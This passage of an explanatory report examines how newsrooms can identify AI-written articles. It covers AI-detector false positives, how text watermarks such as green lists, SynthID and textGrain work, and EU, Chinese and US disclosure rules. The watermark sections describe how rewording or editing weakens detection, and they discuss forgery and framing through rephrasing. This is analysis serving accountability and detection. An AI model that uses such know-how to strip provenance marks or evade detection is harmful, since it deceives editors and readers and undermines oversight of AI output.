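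Even a very low false positive rate matters when nearly all the texts are human-written. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) uses this argument against a competitor with a false positive rate of about 9%, arguing that most of its flags would be wrong in ordinary use. The expected number of false alarms is the false positive rate multiplied by the number of human-written texts. It would be highest if every article in the audit were human-written, and the table shows this upper limit for three estimates of Pangram's false positive rate.

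| False positive rate | False alarms among 17,059 flagged news articles | False alarms among 428 flagged opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Pangram Labs' own figure for news) | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.08% (independent test on news) | 149, or 0.9% | 36, or 8% |
| 0.10% (opinion pieces from before ChatGPT) | 187, or 1.1% | 45, or 10% |

A false positive rate of 0.08% would hardly change the estimate for news. Removing the 149 articles expected to be wrongly flagged would lower the share of AI use from 9.15% to 9.07%. Among the opinion pieces, the same rate would make about one flag in 12 wrong, even if Pangram judges opinion as accurately as news, because a much smaller share of opinion pieces is correctly flagged.

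The 0.08% comes from Jabarian and Imas, and it is less reliable than it looks. They had only 300 human news articles, so a single mistake would be 0.33%, and the published figure appears to be an average over four comparisons with one mistake in total. They also used the threshold that worked best on those same texts. Their test was a simple choice between human and AI, but Pangram labelled nearly nine in ten of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, which is a less reliable label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT was much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use.

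The 0.10% is a better guide for opinion pages because it uses the audit's definition, which includes mixed articles. Pangram flagged five of the 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. With so few cases, the researchers' margin of error runs from 0.04% to 0.23%, which would allow for 18 to 103 false alarms among the 428.

The chance that a flag is wrong also depends on when the article appeared and who wrote it. The five early flags were presumably all wrong. In 2025 Pangram flagged 267 of 7,932 opinion pieces, and at a false alarm rate of 0.10%, only about eight of those flags, or 3%, would be wrong. Flags on veteran columnists are more likely to be wrong. If Pangram flags fewer than 0.5% of their columns, and wrongly flags 0.10% of them, then at least one flag in five is wrong.

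### Accusing one writer

Researchers can estimate how common AI use is by subtracting roughly the right number of false alarms, even if they don't know which articles were wrongly flagged. But an editor about to confront a contributor needs to know whether that particular article was wrongly flagged, and the detector can't determine that.

Reporters may also publish AI-written text without knowing it. In the audit, Pangram labelled a Calexico Chronicle article human but flagged a quotation in it about a school grant as AI. The person quoted had probably used a chatbot to write the statement. Among articles labelled human that contained a fairly long quotation, 3.4% had at least one that Pangram flagged. Reporters who lazily copy from press releases can publish AI text without using AI themselves. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), published by Pangram Labs, reports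 that 48% of the releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about twice the share of a year earlier.

Testing more of a writer's recent work provides less evidence than it seems to, because the detector's errors may not be independent. It could wrongly flag every article by someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. In November 2026 The New York Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert about families divided by politics. Readers complained that AI had written it, and Pangram attributed more than 70% of the text to AI. In *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, Harrison Dupré (2026) then tested several of Alpert's other articles from the same year and got results above 90%. Alpert denied using AI for any of them and said the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's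 editors. The results give an editor good reason to ask questions, but more results of the same kind would not establish whether Alpert used AI.

A better test is to compare reporters' recent articles with their older ones. Russell and colleagues chose ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles and collected 20,132 of their stories, some from well before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged almost none of the early stories, but 15.7% of those from 2023 and 40.4% of those from 2025. The reporters' natural style is unlikely to explain the increase, since they presumably wrote the same way in 2021. None of the ten disclosed any use of AI, and none answered the researchers' emails. An editor could make the same comparison for any contributor with a long enough record and then ask to see notes and drafts, but writers who started after 2022 have no earlier work to compare.

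How certain an editor needs to be depends on what the editor will do with the result. Jabarian and Imas recommend deciding first how many false alarms are acceptable and then setting the threshold to match. A newsroom that only phones writers whose pitches are flagged can accept quite a few, because a false alarm leads only to a phone call with an honest writer. It should accept hardly any before it withdraws an article or names someone in public. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw replied that she had written every word herself, but she did not pursue the job, and she has since changed the way she writes.

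## Can a watermark or a signed record show where an article came from?

Sally McGraw had no good way to refute the detectors that flagged her writing sample, because their results were based on its style. A watermark is instead a statistical pattern that the company running a model puts into the text as the model writes it. Anyone with the company's secret key can test for the pattern later, and a person who happens to write like a chatbot is no more likely to match it than anyone else.

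### How a key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next and readers will rarely care which one does. Normally an arbitrary random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation at every word and check whether the text matches it more often than chance would explain. The pattern is in the words themselves rather than in hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting.

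*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes the "green list", the easiest version to follow. Before each new token, the software puts the previous token through a scrambling function, called a hash, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and draws the next token as usual. After "and", the word "grey" may be green and "overcast" red, but a different preceding word may reverse them. The model therefore uses more green words than chance would produce, without favouring any one word throughout the text.

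A stricter version bans red words altogether, which could stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The bonus avoids this problem because when one word is much more likely than all the others, giving the others a small bonus makes almost no difference.

To test a text, a program rebuilds the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model for this. The result is a score called z:

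z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from γT by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z is above 4. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts score that high.

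Suppose γ is 0.5 and, for simplicity, every word is one token. An unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or 4.2, and the passage counts as marked. Suppose an editor who does not know the lists then replaces half the words. About 65 of the 100 remaining words are green, as are about 50 of the 100 new ones by chance, so the total falls to 115 and z to 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 would score at least that high, so the result is too weak to justify accusing anyone.

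Length makes up for some of this loss. An 800-word article edited to the same degree has about 460 green words, compared with the 400 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 14.1, so z is back at 4.2. Four times as much text doubles the score because the surplus of green words grows in proportion to length, while the variation due to chance grows only with its square root. An editor could therefore test four short articles from one contributor together and learn about as much as from one long article. However, the example overstates how well the watermark survives editing, because in this scheme each changed word also alters the lists for the next word.

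Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small language model had written from news-like prompts. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and about 128 were enough for detection. The test detected 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed had predictable wording, for example where the model was reproducing memorized human text. Among the three-quarters of passages with the least predictable wording, it missed none.

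Anthropic points out that only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermark has no choice of words to influence there. This limit matters for news because a short report of a council meeting, full of names, figures and quotations, gives a model fewer choices than a personal essay does. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarking methods and found that they struggled to perform consistently across predictable text and freer writing.

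### Aaronson's proposal and Google's tournament

The bonus for green words slightly distorts the model's probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a method that avoids this. It uses the key and the preceding words to give every candidate word a number u between 0 and 1. If the model gave a candidate the probability p, its score is u raised to the power 1/p, and the method picks the candidate with the highest score.

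Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" 0.3. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, their scores are 0.37 and 0.18, so the model chooses "grey" despite its lower number. If their numbers are 0.2 and 0.8, their scores are 0.10 and 0.48, so the model chooses "overcast". Over all possible numbers, it chooses "grey" exactly 70% of the time, just as it would without a watermark. The detector looks up each word's number and checks the average, which is about 0.5 in human writing and higher in watermarked writing.

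The drawback is that the same prompt and key always lead to the same word (*MirrorMark*, 2026), so an editor who asked again for a different headline could get the first one back.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some of the randomness in how a language model chooses words. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It changes only how the software draws words, not how the company trains the model. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) explains the steps clearly. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. The candidates then enter a knockout tournament. Two rounds require four candidates, perhaps "grey", "grey", "overcast" and "damp", and m rounds require 2^m. In each match, the key determines a score for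 both words, the word with the higher score advances, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each round has its own scoring. The winner of the final becomes the next word in the text.

A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the words in a text. Words that have won several matches tend to have high scores, so a marked text has a higher total than a human one. To check whether users noticed the watermark, Google used a watermarked model for part of Gemini's traffic, and it reported no significant difference in how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

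### Which models now mark their text

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text to watermark Claude's text, and says it introduced marking to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models as well as those launched since August 2, 2026, although the watermark is less reliable on some older models under certain developer settings. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

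Testing for the mark is in private preview. The groups that can apply include media organisations, fact-checkers, regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Freelancers are not on the list. A magazine could therefore have a freelancer's article tested, but the freelancer could not run the same test before submitting it or check the magazine's result.

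OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI was to switch it on over the following weeks for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Customers who build products on OpenAI's models can use it anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to the detector case by case. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

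Xiang Li, first author of the technical report on textGrain, explained the idea to China Science Daily in 樊晓丽's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance of "warm" is still 50%, and even with a fixed key the model can choose either word. textGrain limits how much of this freedom the key may use up. A lower limit gives more varied answers but less evidence per word.

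The published tests are fairly encouraging for unedited text. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Rewriting weakens the mark considerably. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. OpenAI also says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID's, but Rijo notes that the company has given no figures for that comparison.

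Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated when the watermark can be detected in edited text. They considered a text of n tokens in which a share of about n^−p still carries the mark after editing, and in which the model's uncertainty about each next token is about n^−q. As the text gets longer, a good test can find Aaronson's mark whenever 2p + q is below 1. In its basic form, textGrain's mark requires 2p + 2q to be below 1. If q is 0.4, p has to be below 0.1 for textGrain but only below 0.3 for Aaronson's method, so more of textGrain's marked wording has to survive editing. Because the result applies to very long texts, it does not predict how often the detector will miss a 600-word article. They also constructed a method that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and is still detectable where textGrain is not, so the weakness may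 be fixable.

The 1% setting deserves some caution in a newsroom. In the green-list example, it would correspond to a threshold of about 2.3, which is much less strict than 4. If an outlet tested 1,000 short submissions, 50 of which carried OpenAI's mark, it would find about 40 of those and wrongly flag nine or ten of the other 950, so roughly one flag in five would be wrong. Longer texts would allow a stricter threshold.

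Google was the first of the three to use a text watermark on a large scale, adding SynthID-Text to the Gemini website and app in 2024. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested Gemini's developer interface and found no sign of the mark there, which agreed with what Google had said. By August 2026, InfoQ (2026) was describing SynthID as part of Gemini's production systems. Google has also published the code, so other developers can add the same kind of mark to their models.

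This leaves large gaps. A publisher that builds an AI writing agent on OpenAI's models and wants readers to think people write its articles has no reason to turn the mark on. OpenAI's default also would not have covered the "Bogus Bylines" columns, whose operators used ChatGPT from Iran.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem. Usually, the software running a model adds the watermark as it chooses each word, and the watermark is not stored in the model. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Some researchers have trained models to produce a watermark without added software, but a publisher could still choose a model that has none.

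### Why most people cannot check

Stellman (2026) summed up the position in the title *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. The companies have a reason for the secrecy. Li says an attacker with unlimited access to a detector could keep revising and resubmitting a text until the mark disappeared. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) adds the risk of forgery, in which someone uses the detector's answers to make a text look as if it came from a company's model.

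That study suggests a compromise with two keys, in which the company would let anyone test for the first and keep the second to itself. A forger who had learned to satisfy the public test would usually fail the private one. *DHMark* (2026) has a similar aim but uses evidence that outsiders can verify and only the company can authorise. Either arrangement would help an accused writer more than the present one, but neither is a service that newsrooms can use today.

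Someone can more simply frame a reporter, without forging a watermark, by asking Claude to rephrase the reporter's article and then circulating the watermarked version as the original. An editor should therefore test the text as published or submitted, not a copy sent in by a critic.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a model is marked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do so without the watermark key for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. The test has the model write a number and then choose one of four fruits. Because a watermark depends on the preceding words, changing the number should shift the choice of fruit in a consistent direction. Ten early versions of the test found nothing. In a redesigned version, the probability of a given fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit of the number, compared with 7 and 12 points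 for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

Although that looks like a watermark, the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked model from another company also varied by 59 points. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic marked the two comparison models and one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's. Claude's text probably carries the mark, but a careful researcher could not establish this from outside, and an editor with one suspicious article cannot do so without the company's help.

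### Signing a file

Content Credentials instead attach a signed record to a file. They are an open standard, known as C2PA after the coalition that maintains it. The software that makes or edits a picture, for example, records what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since, so the private key never has to be shared.

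OpenAI has attached these records to images since 2024. Camera manufacturers use the same standard, and Claude adds a record when it produces certain types of file. However, the record can easily be lost through an upload, a change of format or a screenshot, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. In May 2026 OpenAI therefore began to add a SynthID watermark to the pixels of its images too. It also opened a public tool that checks for both signals and reports no conclusion if it finds neither.

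A publisher can use the same method for its own work. It would first get a certificate that ties a signing key to its name. Its publishing system could then sign each photograph or document, or a saved version of an article with the headline, byline and date, and add a new signed entry for every correction. A reader with suitable software could confirm that the file came from that publisher and that nobody had altered it. Text copied out of the file does not carry the signature, so this works better for proving that an article is genuine than for tracing a single paragraph.

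A signed record would have helped with some of the abuses at GamesHub, which put a new name on an old article by Meghann O'Neill. A signed copy from 2024 would show the original byline, provided O'Neill or an archive had kept it. Websites that imitate a local newspaper could not produce that newspaper's signature. But the buyer of a real newspaper would usually get its website, its name and the means to sign new articles. Brown Brothers Media could have signed every story by "Dr. Katherine Chen" as Space Daily, and each signature would have been valid. Readers would at least have learned who owned the site if the certificate had to name the parent company, though Clickout, which denies owning Esports Insider, would presumably have objected to that rule.

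### Three questions about one article

A watermark can help an editor or reader tell whether a particular model was involved in an article, and a publisher's signature can help them tell who published it, but neither shows whether the article is true.

Anthropic says that a watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. If a reporter writes a story in Polish and Claude translates it, the English version carries a full watermark even though every fact is the reporter's own. Ricardo Hausmann's column, which AI had condensed from a longer draft, might have given the same result as a column that AI had written from a one-line request. But a light proofread leaves nearly all of the writer's words in place, so it may produce no detectable mark.

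The absence of a watermark proves very little, because the text may have come from another company's model, be too short to test reliably, or have been edited several times. When Arena Group denied that AI wrote Sports Illustrated's product reviews, a positive test would have been strong evidence against the denial, but a negative one would not have settled the dispute.

A positive watermark test would be especially useful in a case like Jonathan Alpert's, because the test could not mistake his style for a model's, as a detector could. If several of his recent articles carried an AI company's watermark, coincidence would be very unlikely to explain it, and he could be asked what the model had done. If none did, the accusation would be just as strong as before, since he could have used a model that adds no watermark, or no model at all.

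Most of the articles in the earlier cases appeared before these marks were in use, so the table is based on the assumption that the marks existed and that an editor had access to the detectors.

| Case | Text watermark | Signed record | What an editor still had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Margaux Blanchard" in Wired | Could have revealed AI in a long feature, if the model was marked | Would confirm only that Wired published it | Whether the people quoted existed |
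| Personal essays at Business Insider | Nothing, if people made them up | Would confirm only the publisher | Whether the authors and their families were real |
| "Brian Merrygold" at Videogamer | Could have revealed AI in the review | Could have shown that an AI tool made the portrait | Whether anyone had played the game |
| Articles under Ben Touati's name | Could have supported his account | The site's signature would be valid, and his own would be missing | Whether he wrote them |
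| The impostor posing as Caroline Williams | Could have revealed AI in the draft | A pitch signed with Williams's own key would have been hard to fake | Whether the address belonged to her |
| The false quotation in Ars Technica | Too short to test | Would confirm only the publisher | The engineer's original blog post |

Author portraits may be the best place to start, because invented authors usually have one and anyone can check a picture for OpenAI's signals, while only approved organisations can test text. Merrygold's portrait, which apparently came from ChatGPT, may well have had a Content Credential when it was made, though the website could have stripped it. Other image generators may leave no signal. Real writers sometimes use AI portraits too, so finding a signal is a reason to telephone the author rather than proof that the author is invented.

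Neither tool can show whether an article is true. An automated weather report can be fully marked as AI-written and still be correct. Jayson Blair's reports from places he had not visited would have passed both tests, because no AI model was involved and The New York Times did publish them. To catch him, someone had to ask the people in his stories whether he had been there.

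## When must a publisher tell readers that AI wrote an article?

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required a notice on some AI-written text. A publisher can omit the notice if a person has properly reviewed the text before publication and the publisher accepts responsibility for it.

The Act distinguishes providers of AI systems from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or uses it under its own name. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks. A deployer uses an AI system for professional purposes. Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell readers that AI generated or manipulated a text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

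A news publisher is usually a deployer. Journalists who use AI on their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, according to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The publisher also remains the deployer when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control.

Some publishers may also be providers. In the Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), Krisztina Rozgonyi of the Austrian Institute of Technology warns that news organisations that build their own AI systems have further duties. This could close one of the gaps in watermarking. OpenAI leaves its watermark off by default for companies that build on its models, but a publisher would have to mark the output itself if its writing agent counts as its own system.

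### Which articles need a notice

The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines how it interprets these terms. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, whether or not they pay. It informs the public if it communicates knowledge, opinions or facts, so the rule extends to opinion columns. Matters of public interest include politics, the courts, public health, the environment and consumer safety, along with economic, scientific or cultural developments that people may want to debate. The rule covers a lifestyle article comparing the effects of diets on a disease, as well as an AI summary of a newspaper's story about a town council decision. It does not cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

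The rule also doesn't cover advertisements and product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. Whether it covers much of the cheapest AI content is therefore open to dispute. A publisher like Clickout might call its casino guides advertising, but guides that send people to casinos not covered by a self-exclusion scheme seem to concern consumer safety. It is harder to say whether a video game review deals with a cultural development worth public debate.

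Where the duty applies, readers must be able to see the notice when they first come across the article, without using any special tool, so a watermark or a sentence in the terms of use is not enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, comes with free icons that combine the letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better with the extra word. Publishers can put the icon near the headline and, where appropriate, label only the part of the text that AI wrote. The label is meant to tell readers about the text's origin, and the code's drafters say it isn't meant to indicate whether the text is trustworthy.

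### What counts as review

The exemption has two conditions. The text must have gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

According to the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check does not qualify, nor does an editorial policy alone or a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content.

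The exemption no longer applies if an AI tool makes substantive changes to an article after the editor has approved it. A newspaper that automatically rewrites approved stories to suit search engines would presumably need someone to check the new versions.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher should make the name and contact details of whoever holds it easy to find, though these may appear in the site's terms and conditions. A job title such as "editor-in-chief" can replace the name. This would help readers of a site like Esports Insider, who cannot tell which company employs the editorial team.

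Publishers have to keep much less evidence of review than the definition of review suggests. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or press council may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories of the code need a policy that names the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing texts, but they do not have to record the review of each article. A publisher with an excellent policy could therefore be unable to show that anyone had read a particular article.

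Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, advises companies to document their reviews anyway, because an informal review is hard to rely on if an authority asks about it. That seems right, since a line in the publishing system recording who checked the article, when, and against which sources would take a minute to write. The Journalism Funders Forum calls the threshold for editorial control vague, but Rozgonyi thinks regular professional editing meets it. Rozgonyi adds that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing.

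By November 18, 2026, 219 organisations had signed the code's section for deployers, according to a list kept by the European Commission (2026). Few are news organisations, though they include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and the Greek publisher Alter Ego Media. An established newspaper has little to gain by signing, since the Commission's guidelines let it rely on its existing editorial procedures whether or not it signs. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and may count it in their favour when setting a fine, but signing does not prove compliance.

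### Dates and fines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. Publishers had no such transition period. They do not have to add labels to articles published before August 2, but an article that AI wrote in July and a newspaper published in September needs a label unless it is exempt.

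On July 20 the European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines but postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready, and said that they would apply only once adopted. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce most of Article 50. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million could face up to €60,000. Even that could be too much for a local newspaper that makes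 an honest mistake, while a network that earns its money from volume and can move its websites to another company may find the cost tolerable.

### An unreviewed site, a checked draft and a column

Suppose a website publishes 200 AI-written articles a day about politics and health, and nobody reads them first. Every article needs a label, whatever name is on it. Having a second AI system check the articles while a person corrects the grammar would not remove the need for labels, because the Commission gives that as an example of inadequate review. If the site claimed that three editors had reviewed everything, each would have had about seven minutes per article in an eight-hour day, and an authority could reasonably ask how they had checked the facts. Ventures Media told the broadcaster VRT that no editor had reviewed its AI-written articles. If it published them in the same way today, any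 on matters of public interest would need a label.

A newspaper that uses AI more carefully can publish without an AI label. Say a reporter gives Claude the notes from a council meeting, and Claude drafts 700 words. An editor checks the names, figures and quotations against the recording and publishes the story under the byline "Editorial Team". The publisher accepts legal responsibility and gives its contact details. The editor's check and the publisher's acceptance of responsibility meet both conditions, even though the byline doesn't name a person.

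That article will probably carry a detectable watermark, because most of the wording is still Claude's and the text is long enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code's drafters discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with providers. Anthropic must mark the text whether or not an editor later checks it, and the mark does not oblige the newspaper to tell readers anything. An authority that found the watermark would have good reason to ask about the review, but the watermark alone would not prove a violation. An unreviewed article from a model that adds no watermark still needs a label, even though a watermark test would not reveal that AI wrote it.

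CNET's personal finance articles are a harder example. Editors worked on all of them before publication, but more than half still needed corrections. The exemption depends on whether editors properly reviewed the articles, and a competent editor can miss an error. But with errors in so many articles, an authority might well conclude that the review was superficial.

When a columnist submits an AI-written piece, it can be unclear who the deployer is. The newspaper did not use the AI system, and a columnist who wrote the draft at home was not working under the newspaper's control. A professional columnist would then be the deployer and would have to label the piece, although only the newspaper can change the page. Someone who writes a single unpaid column might argue that the use was personal, which the Act excludes.

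Whether a newspaper must label a column will often depend on how it was edited. A column about the bond market, like Stanley Druckenmiller's, concerns an economic development, so Article 50 would apply to it for readers in the EU. The newspaper doesn't need to label it if an editor has checked its facts and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it. Paul Gigot's test at The Wall Street Journal, whether the column reflects the author's own argument, would not be enough without that check. The Financial Times put a note on Ricardo Hausmann's column because its own code prohibits AI in the writing process. If its editors had checked the facts, Article 50 would probably not have required the note.

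Columnists who publish their own newsletters can probably use the exemption too. The Commission's definition of human review does not expressly require a second person, so a knowledgeable author who carefully checks an AI draft and takes responsibility for it seems to qualify, even if nobody else has looked at the text.

### The portrait beside the article

A picture of an invented author may need a label even when the article does not. Article 50(4) also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that could falsely appear authentic. The Commission counts realistic pictures of people who do not exist but plausibly could as deepfakes. On that reading, an AI portrait of "Claire De Wilde" next to her biography would be a deepfake, because it leads readers to believe she is real.

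The exemption for human review in Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies only to text. An editor could check every fact in an AI-written article and lawfully publish it without a label, but an AI-generated portrait of its supposed author would still need one. Pictures generated before August 2, 2026 do not need a label, so publishers can keep using old portraits. Article 50 does not prohibit a false byline, though consumer protection law might apply to it.

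### Should a reviewed article be exempt?

The best argument for the exemption is that the publisher answers for the text. Readers who find a false quotation in a news story need a correction and someone to complain to, and a label provides neither. Without an exemption, publishers would also have to label carefully checked translations and human reports that AI had shortened. These would carry the same notice as articles that nobody had checked before publication, so the notice would tell readers little about which to distrust. The exemption also gives publishers who want to avoid the label a reason to pay for an editor.

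The argument against exempting reviewed AI articles from labelling is that readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a reporter, drafted by AI and then checked, or generated by AI and published illegally without review. The publisher decides whether its own review was good enough, and outsiders will rarely have the evidence to challenge that decision. This weakens a system that relies partly on complaints.

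Some readers also care who wrote the words, even if every fact is right. That interest is fairly weak for a report of a council vote but much stronger for a book review or a personal essay, which people read for one person's judgement and experience. Fact-checking does nothing to protect that interest, so the exemption suits news better than opinion and criticism. For news, a short public record of who reviewed an AI-drafted article would answer much of the objection without putting a warning on accurate work.

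### China and the United States

China's rules depend much less on editorial review. Under the *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, AI services that produce text must generally add a visible notice to it and hidden labels to file metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn readers about content they suspect is AI-generated. A user can ask an AI service for text without the visible notice but must then accept the duty to label it, and the service must keep records of the user for at least six months.

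These rules have no exemption for text that an editor has checked, so readers should learn about AI use more often under them than under Article 50. The rules do less to show who will correct a mistake. The records would also make it easier for the authorities to identify an anonymous writer, which is a serious danger in a country that imprisons journalists.

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose that AI generated ordinary content, as Barnes & Thornburg notes. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50 but covers only images, video and audio. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including those attributed to people who do not exist. Each violation can cost up to roughly $50,000. The agency wrote the rule with customer reviews and advertising in mind, so it may not cover a magazine's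 own product tests, such as those by Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers. The general law against deceiving consumers could still apply.

In early 2026, New York legislators proposed a law specifically for news, the New York FAIR News Act. As introduced, the bill would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially written and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. Article 50, by contrast, lets a publisher choose between a label and a review.

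A law like this would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, partly because it interfered with editors' decisions. Requiring a factual notice about AI is a smaller intrusion than requiring a candidate's reply. The compulsory review may be harder to defend, because the state would be regulating how a newsroom edits its stories.

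### Press councils and newsroom codes

Press councils, which hear complaints about journalism, took up automated news before ChatGPT. In 2019 Finland's Council for Mass Media recommended that publishers tell readers when they used automation to produce the news. Reporters Without Borders and 16 partner organisations launched the best-known international statement, the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, in November 2023. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa led the drafting. The charter calls on media outlets to disclose any use of AI that significantly affects the production or distribution of journalism, and holds them always accountable for what they publish. It is stricter than Article 50 because outlets that accept responsibility for an article should still tell readers about the AI, but it has no complaints process or fines.

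A press council can rule on individual cases. After the German publisher Burda brought out a magazine of AI-generated pasta recipes in 2023, the German Press Council reprimanded it for using AI pictures of the dishes without saying so. German publishers are expected to print such reprimands, but the council cannot fine them. A reprimand can embarrass a newspaper that cares about its reputation among other journalists, but it is unlikely to trouble the owner of a network of content sites, who may never have joined a press council.

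Newsroom codes have more direct consequences, at least for writers, but they differ widely. The Associated Press told its staff in August 2023 to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material and not to use the tools to create publishable content. Crikey prohibits AI writing, while Are Media lets reporters use AI to refine their wording. The Wall Street Journal has different rules for its opinion staff and its outside contributors. A freelancer could therefore submit the same AI-edited article to several publications and break the rules at only some of them, and readers would not know which rules applied.

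Editors have enforced these codes mostly after someone outside the newsroom complained. Ars Technica dismissed Benj Edwards after the man he had misquoted objected, and Crikey removed Jo Tarnawsky's articles after a professor's post on LinkedIn. The writer faced most of the consequences in both cases, although Crikey had never sent Tarnawsky its rules. Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked had no public AI policy. Editors could avoid some of these disputes by sending the rules with every commission and asking writers, when they submit an article, what they used AI for and who checked the result. This would also give a publisher in the EU some of the evidence it needs to rely on the exemption.

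## Who pays when an AI-written article is false?

A publisher in the EU can avoid an AI label on an article by accepting editorial responsibility for it. This adds very little legal risk, because people could already sue the publisher over the article. The main risk is defamation, a false statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. That person or company can sue whoever published the statement, even if someone else wrote it.

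### What the injured person has to prove

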